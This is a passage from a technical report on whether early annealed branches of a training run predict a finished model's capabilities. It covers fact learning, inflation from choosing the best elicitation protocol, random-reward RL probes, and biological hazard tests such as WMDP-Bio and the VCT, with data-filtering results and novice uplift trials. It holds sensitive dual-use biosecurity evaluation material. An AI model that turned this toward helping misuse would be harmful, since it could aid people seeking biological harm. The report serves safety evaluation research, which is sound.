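The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the longest LMEnt run covered 21.6 billion tokens, about a tenth of what OLMo had trained on when its English recall leveled off. The end of an LMEnt run therefore falls in the steep early part of the OLMo curve. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning doesn't follow the learning rate, because learning peaked in the last interval, when the rate was lowest. But lowering the rate can bring out knowledge that a high rate obscures, so part of the late gain may come from the lower rate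 and not from new data.

Both studies fit the simple explanation that a model must see a fact a certain number of times to learn it. It reaches that number early for the capital of France, and late or never for the findings of an obscure paper. Scores on a test of common facts will therefore level off early in the run, while scores on rarer facts will keep rising.

Larger models need fewer exposures. Chang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training data a known number of times. An 8-billion-parameter model memorized them after fewer repetitions than a 1-billion-parameter one. In LMEnt, however, increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages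 but did little for rarer ones.

Frontier models are much larger than the models in these studies, so early in a run they probably finish learning many facts that the smaller models would never learn. The facts they are still learning late in a run are likely to be even rarer than those the smaller models learn late. None of the studies tested hazardous knowledge, so any comparison with it is an inference. Models may well learn textbook microbiology the way they learn capital cities, and details from a handful of specialist papers the way they learn LMEnt's rare facts.

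### Whether a cooldown can supply the missing facts

A cooldown on the ordinary pretraining mixture adds very few exposures. If a fact appears 20 times over a run and the cooldown is 1% as long as the run, the cooldown adds only 0.2 exposures to that fact on average. The anneal data would have to be much richer in the subject to fill the gap.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, show that a model can learn new facts late in pretraining. They resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and, for 100 steps, added material about recent research papers, court opinions and medical cases to every batch. Accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions rose from 34.3% to 37.2% when the added material was the documents themselves, and to 42.3% when it was blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same content. The model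 still got more than half of the questions wrong, and few anneal mixtures will be this concentrated on the subject of a hazard test.

*Train Once, Answer All* estimates that a 1-billion-parameter model robustly acquires the facts in one short text when that text makes up about 0.003% of the training data. If the same share applied to a cooldown of 100 billion tokens, each text would have to account for 3 million tokens. The estimate is uncertain because the measure of knowledge was very noisy. Larger models would presumably need less.

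Too many passes over the same text can reduce a model's factual recall. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 updated Wikipedia pages for 100 passes. Its recall peaked at 37–38% after three to five passes and then fell to 20–23%, although its loss on the text did not get worse. In shorter runs on a larger set of pages, three models learned little or nothing about the less common people and places.

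A real cooldown would probably be less destructive than the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, which used batches of two examples, trained only a small set of added weights and started from models that had already been through post-training. Lee and colleagues found that with batches of 64, repeated text stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then did harm, but larger batches made training more stable. The Mousavi experiment still shows that a falling loss doesn't prove a model has learned the facts in its anneal data.

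Training on varied material works better than repetition. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned 20 invented facts one after another. It then correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first 19 when trained on varied examples, compared with 2.9% when trained on repeated statements. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes models that learn to match search queries to web pages. Raising the number of exposures from 2 to 16 reduced a 600-million-parameter model's accuracy on new queries from 17.9% to 14.5%.

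Facts that a model already partly knows are much easier to bring out. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the code numbers of 800 medical terms. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted its code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct. The model learned these codes in an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the others. After 20 passes, it knew 71.9% of all the codes.

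They also fine-tuned the model on codes for 400 gene-related terms and tested it on held-out terms. Of the 379 held-out terms it had initially got wrong, it got only 5.8% right after fine-tuning, and it already had latent knowledge of most of those. Code numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't work out a missing one from related facts, as it sometimes could with ordinary knowledge. Even so, fine-tuning a branch on one set of facts seems a poor way to give it other facts it has never seen.

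Question-and-answer examples can also make stored facts accessible. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models that had seen facts only as statements produced none of them when prompted to list them. When 5% of the target facts appeared as requests during training, the models produced 38.1% of a separate set that had appeared only as statements, and when 20% did, they produced 74.4%.

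A cooldown that includes some questions and answers should therefore reveal much of what the checkpoint has partly learned, but it can't add facts that are missing from the anneal data. Repeated sampling helps tell the two cases apart, since a right answer that turns up occasionally will probably become reliable after a little training.

### A fact that appears 20 times

Suppose a fact appears 20 times, evenly spread over the run. A branch cut halfway has trained on it about 10 times. (If the data is in random order, the number will be between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time.) Suppose also that every ten appearances halve the chance that the model fails to recall the fact. After $n$ appearances, the chance of recall is $1 - 2^{-n/10}$, which is 50% for the branch and 75% for the finished model. On a test made up of such facts, the branch would understate the finished model's score by 25 percentage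 points.

For a fact that appears $N$ times and a branch cut after a fraction $x$ of the run, the signed error is

$$2^{-N/10} - 2^{-xN/10}$$

The error is smaller if the developer cuts the branch later and larger if the developer saves specialist data for the end. In the right-hand columns of the table, 12 of the 20 appearances fall in the last fifth of the run, and the other 8 are spread evenly over the rest.

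| Branch cut at | Appearances seen, even spread | Signed error (points) | Appearances seen, most saved for the end | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the run | 4 | −51 | 2 | −62 |
| 50% | 10 | −25 | 5 | −46 |
| 80% | 16 | −8 | 8 | −32 |
| 90% | 18 | −4 | 14 | −13 |

Under these assumptions, the error for a branch cut halfway is largest on facts that appear 20 times. When a fact appears 200 times, both models almost always recall it. When it appears twice, the finished model recalls it only 13% of the time and the branch 7%, an error of 6 points. If 30% of a test's questions concern facts that appear 20 times and the rest concern very common ones, the error on the whole test is about 7.5 points.

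The recall curve is invented, and it ignores forgetting. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 20 evenly spaced appearances are half a trillion tokens apart. If that gap exceeds the learnability threshold, neither model learns the fact, and the error is close to zero.

Because models forget, late data also matters more than the example assumes. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model memorized more of their inserted text when it appeared only in the last quarter of the run than when it was spread over the whole run. The finished model had forgotten text that appeared only in the first quarter. The errors in the right-hand columns are therefore probably too small. If specialist text appears only early in the run, an early branch might even recall facts that the finished model has forgotten.

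### Recall curves that would settle the matter

The missing measurement is how recall of specialist facts changes over one large training run, with and without annealing. Researchers could choose harmless facts from a technical field and group them by counting how often each appears in the training data. At several points in the run, they would test both the raw checkpoint and a branch annealed on ordinary data, using more than one question format and repeated sampling.

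The difference between a checkpoint and its branch would show how much knowledge the high learning rate had obscured, and the rise from one branch to the next would show how much the new data had added. If recall of facts that appear 10 to 100 times had leveled off halfway through the run, a developer could mostly ignore later learning when forecasting scores on knowledge tests. If recall was still climbing 80% of the way through the run, the developer would need a correction that depends on how rare the tested facts are. The Olmo models already have public checkpoints and training data, so the experiment would require no new training except the cooldowns.

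## Whether elicitation tuned to a branch carries over to the finished model

Evaluators usually try several protocols on a branch, varying the wording, answer format and scaffold and perhaps adding some light fine-tuning, then report the score from the best one. The 801-30B team, for instance, used the best protocol for each checkpoint. People who think branches understate capabilities consider this search the least a tester should do, while those who think branches overstate them reply that some of the gain comes from the search itself.

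Tuning elicitation to a branch can cause two opposite errors. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate what the branch can do. But a protocol fitted to one branch may suit the next model badly, and if it does, reusing it will understate both the next model's capabilities and the progress between the two.

### How much selection inflates a score

Suppose a hazard evaluation has 100 tasks and the branch's true success rate is 50%. The standard error, the typical chance error in one score, is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 points. Suppose also that the evaluators try 10 equally good protocols and report the highest score. If the errors are independent, that score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 57.7%. The average overestimate is 2.8 points with 2 protocols and 11.2 with 50.

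In practice the errors are correlated, because evaluators usually run every protocol on the same tasks, and an easy set of tasks raises all the scores together. If the correlation between any two protocols' errors is $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With 10 protocols, it falls from 7.7 points to 5.4 when $\rho$ is 0.5, and to 2.4 when $\rho$ is 0.9.

Inflation also shrinks when some protocols really are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this. Leaving out errors that all the candidates share, the best-scoring candidate overstates its true value by an average of

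$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $\kappa_K$ is 1.54 for 10 candidates, and $h^2$ is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences. The table applies it to 10 protocols on the 100-task test.

| Standard deviation of the protocols' true scores | Real gain over the average protocol | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 7.7 |
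| 5 points | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 points | 13.8 | 3.4 |

Evaluators can remove the inflation by choosing the protocol on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, because chance successes on the first set don't raise the score on the second. Splitting 100 tasks in half leaves 50 for the reported score and raises the standard error to about 7 points. They can recover some of the lost precision by repeating the process with the halves swapped and averaging the two scores.

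In published experiments the inflation is usually smaller than in the example. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. But the reference weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so some of that gap is the best prompt's real advantage. When the researchers chose the prompt on some questions and scored it on the rest, the average scores fell by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is probably closer to the true inflation.

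Other searches lost more of their gains on new questions or tasks. In the 17 runs in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) where tuning changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones. *CoTrace* (2026) describes an automated search for better coding-agent scaffolds. Only 9 of the 17 scaffolds that won their search also improved results on a separate set of tasks.

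### Whether a misuser would choose the best protocol too

The best measured score can overstate how often a misuser would succeed. Reporting it is usually defended on the grounds that a misuser would also choose the best protocol. That is right in principle, but the misuser's results depend on true success rates, and evaluators only have measured ones. When all 10 protocols truly succeed half the time, a misuser who copies the winning protocol will succeed 50% of the time, not 57.7%.

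The defense works when the protocols' true scores differ by much more than the noise. If those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, choosing the best protocol gains 13.8 real points, which someone misusing the model could gain too. Evaluators can check this by running the top-scoring protocol and a few of the others on new tasks. If the top protocol keeps its lead, the estimate should include that lead.

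An attacker who can tell whether an attack has worked could also try all 10 protocols on the same target. The relevant figure is then the share of tasks that at least one protocol solves, which could be far higher than 57.7%. Evaluators can report that share directly.

It would be better to report the held-out score and state a safety margin separately than to rely on the inflated score for a rough margin. Including a margin could be defended because evaluators try only a few of the protocols available to a determined group. But the inflation is largest when the test is short and the protocols are equally good, which has nothing to do with how much a misuser could add.

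Selection can also distort a comparison between two branches. If evaluators try 50 equally good protocols on an early branch and only 5 on a later one, the expected inflation is 11.2 points for the early branch and 5.8 for the later one. The later branch could be 5 points better without its reported score being higher. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that a published capability claim applies only to one testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation.

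### Raising scores with random rewards

When light fine-tuning raises a branch's score, it may have drawn out an ability the branch already had or taught it a new one. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tried to tell these apart by running RL with rewards that contain no information. They started from 37 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training. Each run trained the model on 500 computer-generated arithmetic word problems, one per step, then tested it on 200 others. The model attempted each training problem four times, and a coin flip decided whether each attempt earned a reward. In parallel runs, correct answers earned the reward.

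Rewards assigned by coin flip can improve a model's accuracy. GRPO's updates cancel out when averaged over every possible sequence of flips, because each attempt is as likely to be discouraged as encouraged. But a single run gets only one sequence, so the model drifts, and its own attempts determine which directions it can drift in. If some of those attempts work through the problem properly, the run may by chance make that habit more common, which raises accuracy, or make it rarer. The rewards never indicate which answers are correct, so any improvement has to come from what the model already knows and what it can learn from the prompts.

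The training prompts matter a lot. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and in one of 32 runs the model's score on real problems rose from about 20% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. The exact mechanism is still unclear.

The table shows average changes in percentage points at four of the checkpoints.

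| Checkpoint | Score before RL | Change with correct rewards | Change with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion) | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 |
| End of mid-training (50 billion) | 20.5 | +78.9 | −6.7 |

Early in pretraining, neither kind of reward helped, so the model probably had little ability to draw out. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards worked very well, but random ones barely helped. Random rewards produced large gains only in mid-training, whose data included GSM8K-style problems. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model had acquired the relevant skills during pretraining but could not yet combine them readily.

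The large gains were also unreliable. Across all 12 mid-training checkpoints, random rewards raised the average score only from 18.5% to 22.2%, while the best of the eight runs at each checkpoint averaged 56%. Scoring noise can't fully explain this gap, because a model that gets 77.5% on 200 questions is much better than one that gets 13.5%. Reporting the best run therefore makes sense when estimating what a misuser could achieve, but it is a poor guide to what one round of training would usually achieve. The best score also depends on the number of runs. At the end of mid-training, which most resembles a finished annealed branch, the best of the first eight runs reached 23.5%. After 24 more runs, the best score was 78%.

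The results depend on the scoring rules. Of the 15 random-reward runs that ended at 50% or more, 11 scored zero when the answer had to appear in the requested format. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining often answered the question and then wrote a new one, and the scoring program could take a number from the new question as the answer. When the program ignored the new question and everything after it, the checkpoint's score before RL rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. Much of the checkpoint's gain from correct rewards may therefore have come from learning to stop after answering.

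The probe's settings may not carry over between checkpoints either. Mao and colleagues chose the learning rate for these runs after 1,224 exploratory runs, all on mid-training checkpoints. The pretraining checkpoints may have responded weakly to random rewards partly because the settings suited them less well.

A large gain from random rewards would be good evidence that an ability was already within a branch's reach. No improvement from random rewards would be weak evidence that the ability was missing, since correct rewards raised the end-of-pretraining checkpoint to at least 61.5% in every run.

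### Whether fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds carry over

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test of moving elicitation between checkpoints, in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They fine-tuned five checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model on the same mathematics examples, then added the weight changes from each checkpoint to the others without further training. The table gives GSM8K scores for the final checkpoint, which comes from the end of mid-training.

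| What the final checkpoint received | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5 |
| Weight changes from a third of the way through pretraining | 19.6 |
| Weight changes from two-thirds of the way through pretraining | 17.3 |
| Weight changes from the end of pretraining | 70.3 |
| Weight changes from halfway through mid-training | 77.1 |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5 |

Weight changes copied from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as new fine-tuning, while those from early checkpoints ruined the model's performance. But copying weight changes fails more easily than most ways of reusing elicitation. When Lin and colleagues instead repeated the fine-tuning on each checkpoint, all five scores rose by at least 10 points. A developer who wants to treat branches alike should therefore repeat the fine-tuning on each branch with the same training data and settings.

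Research on prompts mostly compares different finished models, and the results are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took prompts tuned for each of eleven models and tested them on the other ten, where they lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts tuned for a Qwen model did worse on a Gemma model than the original prompt. But in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%.

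Scaffolds seem to carry over better than tuned prompts. A scaffold tuned for GPT-5.4 in *HarnessCompass* (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports gains on all six models it transferred a scaffold to, though its held-out set has only 18 tasks. One likely reason is that better error recovery or file handling helps almost any agent, whereas a tuned prompt often corrects one model's particular mistakes.

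Even so, some of the benefit can be specific to the model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a scaffold tuned for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort added 7.3 points at that setting, but only 2.3 points at the settings just below and above it.

Two branches from the same training run are more alike than models from different companies, so elicitation should carry over between them more easily. Carrying it over to the finished model is harder, because post-training can tie a model to a particular scaffold. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model on a scaffold that neither had used in training. The version trained with SFT produced valid submissions 17.7% of the time, and the version trained with RL did so 83.9% of the time.

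*CoTrace* shows how a fixed scaffold can distort a comparison over time. It tested three versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on 300 real software problems, first with one simple scaffold for all three and then with the scaffold tuned for each version.

| Version | Same scaffold for all | Its own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.7 | 37.3 |
| After SFT | 24.7 | 35.0 |
| After RL | 36.7 | 41.0 |

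SFT appears to lower the model's score by 10 points with the shared scaffold, but by only 2.3 points with the tuned scaffolds. The researchers tuned the scaffolds on other tasks, so selection on these problems can't explain the difference. A developer who keeps using a branch's scaffold after post-training could badly underestimate the finished model in the same way.

### The frozen-elicitation test

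To measure how much elicitation carries over, a developer could tune a protocol on one branch, freeze it, and apply it unchanged to later branches and the finished model. The developer would also tune a new protocol on each of those models, using the same number of candidate protocols and the same computing budget. Tuning would use one set of tasks, and the reported scores would come from another. An untuned default protocol would provide a baseline. The scores below are invented.

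| Model | Default | Frozen protocol from the first branch | Newly tuned protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch cut at 40% of the run | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Branch cut at 80% | 31 | 40 | 42 |
| Finished model | 52 | 50 | 60 |

In this example, the frozen protocol works nearly as well as a new one on the later branch but is worse than the default on the finished model. A developer who used only the frozen protocol would measure 20 points of progress from the first branch to the finished model, but would measure 30 by eliciting both with equal care.

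The result also gives the elicitation term in a forecast. Tuning raised the first branch's score by 10 points. If the developer will test the finished model with the frozen protocol, which lowers its score by 2 points, the effect of elicitation is 12 points lower than on the branch. If the developer will tune a new protocol, which raises the score by 8 points, the effect is only 2 points lower.

The test needs a fairly large set of tasks. With 200 held-out tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores is up to about 5 points, so the 2-point gap on the later branch could easily be chance, while the 10-point gap on the finished model probably isn't. Running the best protocols from the finished model on the old branches would show whether the original search missed abilities those branches already had.

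## Biological evaluations

Whether a branch understates or overstates biological capability probably depends on the kind of test. Recall tests measure factual knowledge, troubleshooting tests require the model to explain why a described laboratory procedure went wrong, and long tasks require it to complete many steps with access to search tools and software.

A branch without post-training is at little disadvantage to a finished model on recall tests, because testers can compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. It can also attempt troubleshooting questions that list statements to accept or reject, though it has had little practice at reasoning before it answers. On long tasks, it will mostly fail for reasons unrelated to biology.

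### A recall test and its shortcuts

WMDP-Bio (short for "weapons of mass destruction proxy") is a widely used public test of recall. Experts wrote its 1,273 multiple-choice questions to be harmless but close enough to hazardous knowledge to indicate whether a model has it.

A serious weakness of the test is that models can score well above chance without seeing the questions. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three open models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options.

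The team, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868 "robust" ones. The second is a cloze version of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The tester puts each answer $a$ after the question $q$ in turn and picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token:

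$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $|a|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Dividing by it stops short answers from winning simply because they are short.

### What happens when the training data lacks the subject

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed them on 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing data was more web text. The rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-like examples, in proportions the team chose partly to raise WMDP-Bio scores.

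Two filters removed text related to biological threats. The strict filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, about 8% of the documents in the main run and 9% of those in the anneal. The looser filter passed those documents to a trained classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless, so it removed only about 5% of the documents in the anneal. An appendix to the paper gives results for every combination of the two filters.

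| Filter on main run | Filter on anneal | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Strict | Looser | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

Filtering lowered the multiple-choice score by 6 to 9 points and the cloze score by 10 to 12, leaving the filtered models at about chance on the cloze version. General knowledge hardly changed.

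We can't learn much from the appendix about how the two stages differ. The four filtered models are within 3 points of each other on both tests, and the standard error of a single score on 868 questions is about 1.6 points. Tightening the anneal filter lowered the average of the two tests by half a point when the main run had the strict filter, and raised it by half a point when the main run had the looser one. More importantly, no model had filtering in only the main run or only the anneal.

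Document counts give a rough idea of the anneal's share. The team also trained a model with a much more permissive filter, which removed 0.94% of the 410 million documents in the main run (about 3.9 million) and 2.02% of the 89 million in the anneal (about 1.8 million). So the anneal held nearly a third of the flagged documents but only 9% of the training tokens. Its documents are on average less than half as long as those in the main run, so its share of the flagged text would be closer to a fifth.

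### When a branch's anneal data differs from the main run's

These results suggest a rough limit on the anneal-data error. Removing the subject from both stages lowered the score of a model of this size by about 10 points, so adding it back in the anneal alone would probably restore less than that. A larger model could gain more, as could one annealed on data with a much higher share of biology.

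If a developer filters the main run's data but anneals the branch on an unfiltered mixture, the branch may learn some of what the filter removed. If it does, its recall score will overstate the checkpoint's knowledge. It will also overstate the finished model's knowledge if the developer filters the mid-training data too. The developer might mistakenly conclude that the filter had failed.

If the main run is unfiltered and the branch's anneal is strictly filtered, the branch should instead understate the finished model's capabilities. The branch should keep most of what the checkpoint learned from unfiltered text, because a filtered anneal does nothing specific to remove that knowledge. But the finished model will learn more if its mid-training includes such text, and the branch's score will be too low by roughly that amount.

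Missing knowledge also seems hard to restore with a little further training. The filtered models were substantially resistant to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers. A thief would therefore gain more from a checkpoint whose main run was unfiltered than from one whose main run was filtered, even if a filtered annealing branch had made the two look similar.

Anneal data can also raise a recall score without teaching any correct facts. In another experiment, the team trained filtered models on false biology documents to plant wrong beliefs, but scores often rose. The team suspects that the biology-themed text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

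Shortcuts can even reverse the ranking of two models. Among the models with a strictly filtered main run, the one with the looser anneal filter scored higher than the one with the strict anneal filter on the full WMDP-Bio test (41.2% to 39.9%) but lower on the robust questions (33.9% to 34.7%). Its lead on the full test came entirely from the shortcut questions, on which it scored 56.8% to the other's 49.1%. A developer comparing anneal mixtures should therefore use the robust questions.

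A low recall score is also less reassuring if the model can look things up. The team used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well with the abstract, so a branch that has never learned a fact might still use it when a search tool supplies it. The team points out, though, that a person with the same search tool could read the results directly, so the model may not add much.

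### How much post-training adds to recall

*Deep Ignorance* also reports tests of two open models before and after post-training. These may be the closest public measurement of how much post-training raises scores on a hazard-related test.

| Model | Full test | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 → 66.4 | 58.3 → 56.5 | 42.9 → 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 → 63.9 | 52.4 → 53.7 | 36.2 → 38.1 |

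The changes range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 3. When the team trained their own annealed models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice examples, the robust score also rose by only about 2 points, whether or not they had filtered the training data. The anneal already contained more than 8 billion tokens of instruction-like examples, so the models had little left to learn about the multiple-choice format. A branch annealed on plain web text could gain much more, as the small model tested by Bunn and colleagues did.

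In these comparisons, the model answers without reasoning first. The gap could be wider if the developer lets the finished model reason at length. 801-30B gained 12 points on MMLU-Pro after SFT, but many of those questions require calculation, and reasoning probably helps less on questions that test factual recall.

For a branch cut early, the facts the model would have learned in the rest of the run probably matter more than post-training. OLMo 2 7B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens, scored 15 points higher on the robust questions than the team's unfiltered model, which trained on 550 billion. Part of that difference comes from better data and tuning, but it is several times larger than any change from post-training in either model in the table. A test of rarer facts would probably show an even larger difference.

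### Troubleshooting laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists answering within their own specialties scored 22.1%. In April 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. The checkpoint scored 64.7% on a similar test about high-concern human pathogens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam scored 52% on the VCT and 61% on the pathogen test, and that experts scored 31% on the pathogen test.

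Like Anthropic's snapshots, this checkpoint had already been through post-training, so to estimate a branch's error we have to consider what post-training would change.

All-or-nothing scoring makes small improvements look large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question lists 4 to 10 statements and the model must pick out all the true ones. If the model judges each of $k$ statements correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is $q^k$. The table uses $k = 6$.

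| Statements judged correctly | Questions fully correct |
|---|---|
| 78% | 23% |
| 85% | 38% |
| 90% | 53% |

On these assumptions, the gap between the virologists and GPT-5.5 corresponds to only about 12 points of accuracy per statement. If post-training raised a branch's accuracy per statement from 85% to 90%, its score would rise by 15 points. The exact figures will differ because real statements within a question are related. Still, a developer could get a steadier measure from a branch by also reporting the share of individual statements it judged correctly.

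A branch probably does worse on questions without listed answers. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols as short-answer questions, and that every model in the comparison scored below the median expert's 42%. The same models all beat the average human score on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. A branch would also have trouble producing a focused answer.

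Some questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) include images, which a text-only branch can't process. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used only the 101 text-only questions, which are too few to detect most differences between neighboring branches.

The anneal data should inflate scores on SecureBio's questions less than scores on WMDP-Bio. SecureBio's questions are harder to find online, so they are less likely to have leaked into the anneal data, and a model can't solve a troubleshooting problem just by recalling one sentence from a paper. Extra papers, extra protocols and examples of step-by-step reasoning could still help it.

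### Long tasks with tools

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, such as writing code for a liquid-handling robot. Leading models match or exceed experts on it. The paper argues that question-and-answer tests can establish expert-level knowledge but not the ability to apply it over many steps with tools.

Even a model with full post-training loses points on ABC-Bench for trivial reasons. SecureBio judged that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple errors with the tools, such as wrong indentation in a script. An annealed branch would make such errors far more often.

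Access to tools may also account for much of what a model can do in real projects. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a harmless project in which GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments for an automated laboratory. The project's largest improvement came after the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and data-analysis software. The team improved two of the materials at the same time, so the tools account for only part of the gain.

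Models are quickly getting better at long biological analyses. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of benign data-analysis problems. GPT-5 scored below 5% on the original version of the test. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, so we can't use these figures to estimate the size of a branch's error. But a correction based on an older model could easily be too small.

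As with gpt-oss, refusals complicate any comparison with a finished model. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused most of the prompts in SecureBio's other agentic test, though some refusals still contained partly correct answers. A developer should therefore compare the branch with a version of the finished model that doesn't refuse.

### Whether high scores mean real help

Even if a branch predicted the finished model's biology scores perfectly, the developer would still need to know how well those scores predict what someone could do with the model's help. Controlled trials with novices have produced conflicting results on this question.

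Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Anthropic measured smaller improvements in a trial of planning tasks, 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

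Physical laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use leading models with the safety classifiers switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

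So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Participants with models got further on average and led at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore provide a useful benefit, but they probably don't make success four times as likely.

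A common explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill, which no model can give them through text. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from the published trials that models help mainly with digital tasks. But a reanalysis from November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that bad advice also contributed. It examined a step in which participants had to choose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original coding credited 56 people in the model group with the right choice, and 12 of them went on to succeed. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on step from 21% to as much as 41%.

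Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. Post-training tends to produce both kinds of improvement. A novice would struggle to get any useful advice from a branch without post-training, even if it scored well on WMDP-Bio.

People also fail to get the most out of models. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that novices with models scored 28% on the VCT, while recent models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices used older models, which explains some of the gap, but Zhang, Knight and colleagues also found that models alone often outscored the novices they were helping.

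Factual scores are a weak guide to how much practical help a model can give. A very low score from a model without search tools is some evidence that it can't help much, but a high score shows only that the model meets one requirement. Troubleshooting scores are more relevant because wrong advice held participants back, but mid-2025 models already beat experts on such tests while making little measurable difference to whether participants finished the work.

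### The likely error for each kind of test

The table gives rough judgments of each part of the signed error relative to the finished model, tested without refusals. Only the first entry under recall is based on direct before-and-after scores.

| Source of error | Recall | Troubleshooting | Long tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing post-training | −3 to +2 if models answer at once | −10 or more | Most of the finished model's score |
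| Facts still to come | A few points late in the run, 10 or more early | Probably smaller than for recall | Small by comparison |
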